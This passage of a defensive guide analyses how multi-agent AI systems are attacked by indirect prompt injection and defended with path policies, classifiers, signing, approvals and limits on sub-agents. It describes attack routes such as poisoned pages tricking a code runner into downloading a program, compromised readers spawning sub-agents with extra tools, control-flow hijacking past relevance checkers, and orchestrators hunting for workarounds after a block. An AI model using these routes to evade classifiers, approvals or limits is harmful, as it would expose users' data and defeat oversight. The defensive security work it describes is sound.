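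In tests by Pandey and colleagues, nine language models approved the individual actions in such examples almost every time, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs. The team also tested a simpler problem, in which an agent's separate disclosures together exceeded what the user had consented to. An open model did this in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combined disclosures stopped every violation. These tests used single agents, and dividing the work among sub-agents can make a combined check harder because each sub-agent's log may cover only part of the run.

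### SEAgent's rules for paths

One way to check combinations is with rules about the route information takes. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built SEAgent, which records each run as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and document databases, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. The rules are a form of mandatory access control, which means the system enforces them whatever the agents decide.

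SEAgent relies on labels assigned in advance. Each tool has five labels, which describe what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is private, and whether that output is trusted or "unfiltered". Each agent has a trust label, and databases have labels for trust and privacy. A policy consists of a path, a condition on the labels, and a response (allow the action, deny it or ask the user).

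For example, one policy denies any path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. In the download example, the path runs from the supplier's page through the web reader, orchestrator and code runner to the program. SEAgent should block the last step no matter how convincing the false error message is.

Without a defence, indirect injections succeeded in 39.1% of cases on the AgentDojo benchmark and in 7% to 46% on the InjecAgent benchmark, depending on the type of harm. SEAgent reduced the rates on both benchmarks to 0%. It also stopped every attack that entered through a poisoned document database, where 50% to 80% succeeded without a defence. Ji and colleagues state that these results assume proper labels, which a model proposed and people corrected. A missing label or policy can be dangerous because SEAgent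 allows any action that no policy matches.

Ji and colleagues measured false positives on a different set of tasks, API-Bank, and found only two, both among the tasks with three or more tools (5.13% of those tasks). In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also remove the protection against instructions injected there.

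The supplier assistant would probably trigger far more false alarms. If the developer rated email as moderately sensitive, the policy above would stop the messenger from emailing anyone about the results once the web reader had opened a page. Asking the employee each time would avoid the block but require more approvals. It might be better to mark only the validated records from quarantined readers as trusted, since SEAgent's definition of that label covers output that someone has filtered or verified.

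There is little evidence on how well SEAgent protects multi-agent systems. In the one case study, a search agent from an untrusted source asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the request. Ji and colleagues also ran a benchmark with five and nine agents, but they enforced no policies and measured only speed and completed tasks. The algorithm in their appendix matches a policy only against paths with the same number of nodes. As written, it would miss an instruction that passed through three agents if the policy had one wildcard between two tools. Their examples suggest they intended the wildcard to cover longer chains, but a developer should test this before relying on it.

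### Fourteen routes and four defences

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy tested a wider set of defences on a system that analyses financial documents. The system had an orchestrator and five other agents, which handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They defined 14 attack routes and wrote 50 payloads (attack texts) for each. They started from handwritten examples, varied them with templates, and revised those that failed against the agents' system prompts. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

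| Where the attack acts | Routes and success rates without the added defences |
|---|---|
| User's request | Override instructions 22%, imitate the system 18%, redefine the task 16% |
| Tool results | Poisoned document 48%, response from an outside service 44%, tool description 42%, changed data format 38% |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned report 36%, imitation of a system message 34%, overlong message that crowds out instructions 28%, unauthorised delegation 26% |
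| Orchestrator's coordination | Misrouted task 32%, corrupted final result 28%, prevention of shutdown 24% |

They then added four defences. Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message. A sanitiser at every agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and uses a classifier to look for instructions. Role-based tool access blocks tools outside an agent's role at the gateway. Anomaly detection looks for unusual communication between agents. The next table gives the attack success rate (%) for each defence alone and for all four together.

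| Defence | User's request | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Message signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Boundary sanitiser | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Role-based tool access | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but their table doesn't support the 4.2% figure. They say they weighted the overall rate across all 14 routes, which have equal numbers of payloads. The table's columns cover three, four, four and three routes, so the combined rate is (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14, or 3.2%. The same calculation gives 31.2% for the baseline, which matches the published figure.

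The error makes the defences look slightly worse than the table does. Also, none of the four combined rates corresponds to a whole number of successes, and the paper doesn't explain why. With 50 payloads per route, each column should represent 150 or 200 attempts, so a rate of 1.2% would be 2.4 successes out of 200, and 3.8% would be 5.7 out of 150.

The sanitiser checks every message entering or leaving an agent and limits message length to stop overlong messages, so it is also odd that the rate for attacks between agents stayed at 31%.

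Role-based tool access has the most believable results. Paul and Nandy say it eliminated privilege escalation but only reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 34%. Those attacks can still succeed because an agent can do harm with the tools its role requires.

The experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. The baseline for each route is the highest rate among the three, so it describes a worst case across old models rather than a typical system today. The researchers revised their payloads to get past system prompts but didn't revise them to get past the four defences, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may do better. They don't report how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed.

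*Beyond Single-Model Injection* is a paper from the AIWILD workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to its slides, although the paper's footer cites the conference proceedings. The workshop appears to be Agents in the Wild (2026), which accepts ongoing work, has a track for four-page papers and is non-archival, so acceptance there doesn't put a paper in the proceedings. It requires authors to use ICML's style file, which may explain the footer. The table's results are best treated as preliminary, and nobody appears to have replicated them.

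### What a signature proves

A program signs a message by using a secret key to compute a short code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. This protects against forgery and changes in transit, which matters when agents on different computers or at different companies exchange messages. If the orchestrator and its sub-agents run inside one program, the program already tracks which sub-agent returned each result, so signatures add little.

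A signature doesn't show that the report is true or that its author was free of outside influence. If the dishonest supplier's page deceives the web reader, the web reader's false report gets a valid signature. Paul and Nandy argue that signing prevents poisoned reports because injected instructions can't forge signatures, but by their own definition a compromised agent writes the poisoned report, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature.

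It is therefore unclear how signing alone cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The test may have inserted unsigned messages, or the record of origin may have led the system to reject some signed ones. Paul and Nandy also don't list overlong messages among the attacks that signing prevents. If that route had kept its 28% success rate, the average for the four routes would have been at least 7%, more than the 2.8% reported. Signing can even help an attacker if the orchestrator treats a verified identity as a reason to believe a report, as Mao and colleagues found with one model.

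### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where information came from and which agents handled it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, places these labels where content enters, policy checks where an agent asks for permission, and logs at every step between them. With these controls, a program could refuse to run a download whose address came from a stranger's page, even if the orchestrator ordered it.

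A model mixes its inputs, so after the orchestrator has read six suppliers' reports and written a brief in its own words, ordinary code can't determine which report influenced which sentence. It is safest to assume that every report influenced every sentence, but then every later brief carries the untrusted label, and the label no longer distinguishes a dangerous action from a routine one. Separate typed values, each with its own label, avoid much of this problem because the code can copy them without a model rewriting them.

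A decision based on an accurate label can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that a team of agents could preserve the full record of where information came from and still attach the wrong permission to it. They recommend having ordinary code check the exact object, action and destination before an agent acts. Even with these checks, labels track copied data better than they track influence. In the €4.10 example, a rule that tracks only copied values would miss the link if the model produced a lower number.

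### Classifiers where work changes hands

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces the human approver with a classifier, which runs when the orchestrator delegates work to a sub-agent and again when the sub-agent returns its results. The first check is necessary because the sub-agent receives the orchestrator's brief as its user's message. A classifier that checked only the sub-agent's context would treat the task as authorised, even if the user had never asked for it. During delegation, the classifier can still compare the brief with the user's request and block the handoff.

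The second check looks for a sub-agent that an injection compromised while it was working. According to Anthropic, it reviews the sub-agent's full action history and, if it finds a problem, adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them. A web reader that opened one ordinary page and passed on a false error would leave a harmless-looking history, so this check could miss it. Auto mode is more likely to stop the download at the next handoff, when the orchestrator tells the code runner to run a stranger's program, because its default rules cover untrusted outside code.

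The classifier receives the user's messages and the agents' tool calls, but not the agents' explanations or the tools' output. This keeps most hostile text out of its input and prevents agents from using their explanations to influence its decision. However, the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

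Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

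Later tests had better results, but they are weaker evidence about injections than they appear. In July 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to inject Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But according to Anthropic, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on its latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. A separate exercise with Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

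An attacker can also write a request that looks like part of the task, such as a request to download a price viewer when the task is to compare prices. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that got past checkers that assess whether each call to an agent is related to the user's objective and likely to further it, even when advanced models did the checking. The paper proposes ControlValve, which works out in advance which agents may call which others, then enforces that list along with rules for each call.

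The more messages a classifier checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. The classifier in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies independently to each message, a harmless task with 15 messages has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty sub-agents that each receive one brief and return one report, there are 40 messages and the chance is 61%.

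### Unusual messages

An anomaly detector checks the pattern of messages between agents as well as their content. The developer specifies which agents usually exchange messages, how often and in what order, or the detector takes this from a record of normal runs. It then flags departures, such as a web reader that suddenly writes to the messenger. It can detect a new kind of attack, but only if the attack changes the pattern. The attack in the download example may not change it, because the orchestrator also briefs the code runner in many ordinary tasks.

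The detector in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* cut attacks on the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 4.5%, which the researchers describe as catching 84% of them. However, it runs asynchronously, so the agents don't wait for its result, and it can read messages but not change them. Another component therefore has to stop the action, and the alarm may come too late for it to do so.

Paul and Nandy don't report how often the detector raises false alarms, which is essential to know when attacks are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and the detector catches 84% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. Only about one alarm in 13 would be real, and reviewers would soon come to expect each alarm to be false.

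### How many requests a person can check

Human approval has the same weakness, and Anthropic has measured it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably for safe actions, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a separate experiment, a research company replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

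Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The decline within a session is still a serious problem for systems with many agents, because one person receives the prompts from all of them.

If N agents each request approval λ times an hour and checking a request properly takes t minutes, the approver needs Nλt minutes of every hour. At six requests per agent per hour and half a minute per request, five agents take up 15 minutes of each hour and twenty take up all of it. An approver who can't keep up will either delay the work or stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

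To judge a request, the approver needs to know what will happen, which agent made the request, what the user originally wanted and where the important details came from. A prompt to let the code runner open a price viewer looks harmless. The employee is much more likely to notice the attack if the prompt shows that the program comes from the sixth supplier's site, that the site's text suggested it, and that the task was only to compare prices. SEAgent's approval requests show the path the information took and the policy it triggered. Codex labels each request with the agent thread that sent it and lets the user open that thread before answering.

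If the prompt includes the agent's own explanation, it should keep that explanation separate from these facts, because an attacker may have shaped it. The prompt should also show related actions together, because an employee who approves six emails one at a time may not notice that the sixth contains prices from the first five.

If Codex can't show an approval request, the action fails and the parent agent receives an error. The parent then has an unfinished task and a reason to look for a workaround, which is the situation that control-flow hijacking exploits. Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block, and stops to ask the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

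A developer can save the approver's attention for decisions that need it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may disagree with plans more often, or they may review them more carefully because a plan shows several actions at once and comes up less often. For the supplier assistant, code could restrict the code runner's downloads to an approved list and the messenger to known contacts. The employee would then approve only purchases, new recipients and emails that contain contract prices.

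## Setting limits on number, nesting and concurrency

After settling permissions and approvals, a developer still needs to limit how many sub-agents the system can create. The limit can apply to the total created during a task, the number running at once (concurrency), or the number of levels below the orchestrator (nesting depth). A developer can also cap the money or time a task uses. Products mostly set defaults for concurrency and depth, but not for the total.

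### Product defaults

In June 2026, Codex allowed six open agent threads and a nesting depth of 1, according to OpenAI's documentation, so the main agent could create sub-agents but they couldn't create their own. As of November, Anthropic's limits for Claude Code are higher, at 20 running sub-agents per session and three levels of nesting. The Claude Agent SDK has the same two settings. In September, Kelly reported the same defaults for the SDK, and no default spending limit, in *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, a post for a company that sells agent controls.

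OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a nesting depth of 5 as of October. Each agent can have five active children (sub-agents it started itself) and run eight at once. Cursor, another coding tool, has no fixed limit, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *What is maximum sub agent creation limit?*

| Product, 2026 | Created in total | Running at once | Nesting depth | Money or time |
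|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June | No limit listed | 6 | 1 | 30 minutes per worker in batch jobs |
| Claude Code, November | No limit | 20 per session | 3 | Optional limit on each sub-agent's turns |
| Claude Agent SDK, September | No limit listed | 20 | 3 | Optional spending limit |
| OpenClaw, October | No limit listed | 5 active children per agent, 8 running | 5 | Optional time limit per sub-agent |
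| Cursor, July | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Not given | Not given |

Claude Code's limit of 20 concurrent sub-agents has exceptions. A fork that the user starts by command counts toward the limit but never has to wait for a place. A finished sub-agent that resumes work also counts but isn't checked against the limit, so the total can exceed 20. Sessions in a mode called ultracode have no concurrency limit, and agent teams and scripted workflows have separate limits. For runs with dozens to hundreds of agents, Anthropic offers SDK developers a Workflow tool, which moves coordination into a script that runs outside the conversation.

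Codex has an experimental batch tool that starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, so a file with 1,000 rows produces 1,000 workers, though only a few run at a time. The developer can require each worker to return a JSON object with a fixed shape, but the fields in OpenAI's example are all text, so a worker could still return an attacker's instruction in one of them.

The companies explain their limits mostly in terms of cost and reliability. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, which use more tokens, time and local computing resources and make the cost harder to predict. OpenClaw limits the number of children to prevent "runaway fan-out". In the Cursor thread, a user tried to start more than 40 sub-agents, and the load overwhelmed the process that ran them. Some never started, and the main agent lost its connection to the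 workspace. The reply recommended starting a handful at a time, in waves.

None of these explanations mentions prompt injection. Anthropic discusses hostile text in sub-agents' reports separately from its limits, and warns that scanning reports is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can access. A default of 20 is therefore no evidence that 20 sub-agents are safe or that more would be dangerous.

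Default nesting limits have also moved in opposite directions within a year. In February, the source code of OpenClaw (2026) set the default depth to one, with a comment that sub-agents should not have children unless the user opted in. By October the default was five. Claude Code allowed five levels in June, according to a changelog entry quoted by Kno2gether, a third-party guide. It now allows three.

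Developers who rely on the SDK's default limits should check them again after each update, because the limits are missing or different in releases that bundle a Claude Code version earlier than 2.1.219. Limits also matter more with some models than others. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and it advises developers to set limits as well as tell the model when to delegate, because instructions influence delegation without enforcing a limit.

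### How nesting multiplies agents

If each agent can have b children and there are d levels below the main agent, the number of descendants is

b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 3,905 |
| 20 | 20 | 420 | 8,420 | 3,368,420 |

OpenClaw's defaults of five children per agent and five levels of sub-agents allow 3,905 descendants. Its limit of eight running children applies to each agent separately, so it doesn't reduce that number when each agent can have only five active children. In practice, the system would probably run out of computing resources or money first. Claude Code's limit of 20 running sub-agents applies to the whole tree in a session, apart from the exceptions above.

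Depth also affects what reaches the orchestrator. In OpenClaw, each agent combines its children's results before reporting to its parent, so an injection read at the fifth level has to survive four rounds of rewriting to reach the main agent. Some injections will be lost along the way, but those that get through may look like an ordinary request from another agent, as happened when the SQL agent in OMNI-LEAK paraphrased the attacker's text.

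The ability to create agents is itself a permission that is valuable to an attacker. A Claude Code sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task instructions. If nested sub-agents also inherit the main conversation's tools by default, as Anthropic's description suggests, a compromised web-reading agent could launch a sub-agent with an email tool that it lacks itself and give it instructions. The session's permission checks would still apply.

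The reliable way to prevent this is to leave the Agent tool, which starts sub-agents, off the reader's tool list. Setting the depth limit to 1 does the same for nearly every sub-agent in the session. Listing the types of sub-agent that the reader may start does not work, because Claude Code enforces such a list for an agent that runs the main conversation but ignores it in a sub-agent's definition.

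### Concurrency and total reading

A concurrency limit slows a system's reading without reducing the total amount it reads. If each reader takes a minute per page, five readers running at once read 2,400 pages in eight hours, and twenty read the same pages in two hours. With the earlier illustrative rates, both teams have a 4.7% chance of at least one compromise. Running sub-agents in waves, as the Cursor reply recommends, keeps the software stable but doesn't change that chance.

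A low concurrency limit gives people more time to react. If someone takes ten minutes to notice an attack and stop the system, five readers that each open a page a minute will have opened another 50 pages, while twenty will have opened 200. A low limit also reduces the number of approval requests that arrive at once.

A spending limit does restrict the total, because every page a model reads costs money, but it is a crude tool. With a $5 budget, a reader that costs five cents per page can read 100 pages, while one that costs half a cent can read 1,000. Switching to the cheaper model would multiply the exposure by ten, and cheaper models are often easier to deceive. An attacker can also stop the work by using up the budget, for instance with the kind of endless page that Google found on the web.

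To restrict exposure directly, a program has to count the items agents read and block further fetches after a set number. None of the products above lists such a setting, so the developer has to write it.

### Performance with more agents

A limit on sub-agents is a drawback only if more of them would do better work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, since revised), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They used six benchmarks and nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and total computing budget.

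On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. Teams with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another followed the news. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. The teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages. On web browsing, the task closest to the supplier comparison, an orchestrated team scored only 0.2% higher.

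The number of agents had no significant effect by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This comes from a regression in which the effect of the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) is

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations from the mean. The effect reaches zero at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the mean, which is a success rate of about 45%.

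That number is less certain than it may seem. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software engineering and terminal tasks, but those benchmarks were among the six. It is still plausible that a team adds less when one agent already does well. If so, better models weaken the argument that teams improve performance.

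The main comparison used at most four agents. In a separate test of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while gains for orchestrated teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro diminished beyond five. Kim and colleagues also estimate that the number of reasoning turns grows as

2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

for n agents, or about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that each agent has too little left for reasoning beyond three or four agents. This holds for a fixed budget, which averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial. Anthropic's research system gained from delegation partly by using far more tokens than a single agent, so it doesn't contradict them.

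When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in orchestrated teams, giving the stronger model to the sub-agents worked better than giving it to the orchestrator in all three model families. The security paper OMNI-LEAK similarly suggested using the more robust model for the agent that reads untrusted content.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested every team size from one to eight. The agents took turns discussing an exam question, and each could read everything said so far. With larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the team grew. To check whether longer conversations alone caused the decline, the researchers added filler so that every team had the same amount of text. Accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

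With 17 questions per subject and three repetitions, those percentages appear to represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The four-answer difference between four agents and eight is weak evidence for an ideal team size. The models were also old (Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5), and agents that debate one question have little in common with agents that divide up web pages to read.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents on eight web development tasks. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, which they call the empirical optimum, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. For example, if one agent uses 100 tokens and eight use 60 each, use per agent falls by 40% but the total rises from 100 to 480. The test of team sizes also didn't measure the quality of the work, so the results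 don't show that eight is the best number for the task.

The sizes that these studies favour, between about three and eight, can't serve as safety limits because none of the studies included an attacker. Their results do weaken the argument that a low limit on sub-agents greatly reduces performance, at least for tasks that don't divide into independent parts. Isolation can still be a good reason to divide a task that one agent could do just as well.

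### Choosing roles and limits for the supplier assistant

The design should start with roles, because a new permission adds more risk than another copy of a quarantined reader. The original assistant had five roles below the orchestrator. Since a program now fetches both web pages and emails, the web reader and mailbox reader have the same level of trust, and neither has any permissions. The developer can merge them into one role, the quotation reader, and start a new copy for each page or message. Each copy fills in the fixed record for one item and can't create other agents because it has no tools.

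The code runner calculates costs and needs a network connection only to download software. If the developer installs that software in advance and removes the connection, the code runner can take over the database agent's read-only queries. The merged analyst reads only company records and validated quotations, and cannot send anything out. Merging the two roles without removing the connection would have been a mistake, because one agent would have had both contract prices and network access.

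The messenger stays separate because it is the only sub-agent that can contact anyone outside the company. It can write only to the six known suppliers and can't query the database. The employee approves any email that contains a contract price or sets a target price, like the €4.10 in the earlier example.

The developer can then calculate an exposure budget, the number of untrusted items the system may read. The chance of harm from n items is, again, roughly nqpr (the hostile share q, the chance p of compromising a reader, and the chance r that this leads to harm). If h is the largest acceptable chance of harm per task, the budget is

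n ≤ h/(qpr)

Suppose the company runs 1,000 comparisons a year and accepts a 1% annual chance that an injection leads to a harmful action, such as emailing contract prices. Then h is 0.001% per comparison. Let q be 1% and p be 0.2%, as before. If readers return free text and r is 75%, close to the value from the adapted attack by Liang and colleagues, the budget is 0.67 items, so the system can't safely read even one page. If the fixed record lowers r to 1%, an assumption the developer has to test, the budget rises to 50 items.

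A comparison needs two pages and up to three recent messages from each of the six suppliers, at most 30 items in total. The developer also allows six retries for technical failures and counts each retry as another read. The maximum of 36 reads is within the budget.

The remaining limits follow from this work:

| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Items read | 36 | 30 pages and messages, plus six retries |
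| Sub-agents created | 38 | One reader per read, one analyst and one messenger |
| Running at once | 6 | One reader for each supplier, so that a slow site doesn't delay the others |
| Nesting depth | 1 | No sub-agent has work to delegate |
| Retries | One per item, six in total | A page can't keep failing to get more attempts |
| Time | 10 minutes | Six waves of readers at up to a minute each, plus the analysis and email |
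| Spending | $3 | Twice the expected cost, if each read costs two cents and the other agents cost about 80 cents |

The program that fetches the pages should enforce the limits on items, readers and retries. If the developer builds the assistant with Anthropic's SDK, the SDK's existing settings can enforce the depth, concurrency and spending limits, and a separate rule can stop Claude from starting forks. When the assistant reaches a limit, it should show the employee a comparison with the missing prices left blank, because an orchestrator that looks for another way to get the last price would recreate the conditions for the download attack.

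The task now uses 38 sub-agents instead of the original five, but 36 of them are readers that can only fill in a record. The limit on total reads matters most for security. With 60 suppliers, the assistant would need 360 reads, far more than the budget of 50, and lowering concurrency from six to three wouldn't help. The developer would have to reduce the number of reads, show that r is lower than assumed, or accept more risk.

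### Testing the limits

The design depends heavily on p and r, so the developer should measure them separately. To measure p, testers write hostile pages and emails for the actual reader and revise them after each failed attack. To measure r, they can skip the reader and write its records themselves, using any values the format allows. This shows what an attacker could do with complete control of a reader.

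A small test can't show that an attack's success rate is very low. If testers make m independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/m. Testers would need about 300 failed attempts to support an r of 1%, and 1,500 to support a p of 0.2%. Revised versions of one attack aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Testers should also attack the limits themselves. A test page could time out to use up the retries, or contain enough text to exhaust the budget. In Claude Code, testers should check whether resumed sub-agents or forks can exceed the concurrency limit. They can also run the same 30 items through one reader, six readers and 30 readers, and compare the number of harmful actions. Because there is no published experiment to rely on, a company's own results may be the best evidence it can get on how many readers to allow.

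### When to use one agent or none

Anthropic recommends keeping work in the main conversation when it needs frequent exchanges with the user, has phases that share a lot of context, or involves only a small, quick change. It also considers a single session or sub-agents more effective than a team of communicating agents for sequential tasks and edits to the same file. These recommendations concern performance, but they also suit security when the agent reads only trusted material, because a quarantined reader would have no hostile content to contain and extra agents would only add messages to check.

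A single agent can also be reasonable for untrusted material if an attacker would gain little. An agent that summarises public news, holds no private data and can open only approved sites might produce a misleading summary, but an attacker could not use it to steal or damage anything. Giving the same agent access to the company's mailbox would change that, even with no other agents involved.

The supplier assistant may not need an orchestrator either. If employees always compare the same six suppliers, a developer can write an ordinary program that fetches the pages, calls a model to fill in each record, and displays the results. There is then no planning model for the suppliers' text to influence. If the suppliers publish prices in a format that ordinary software can read, the company can compare them without a language model.
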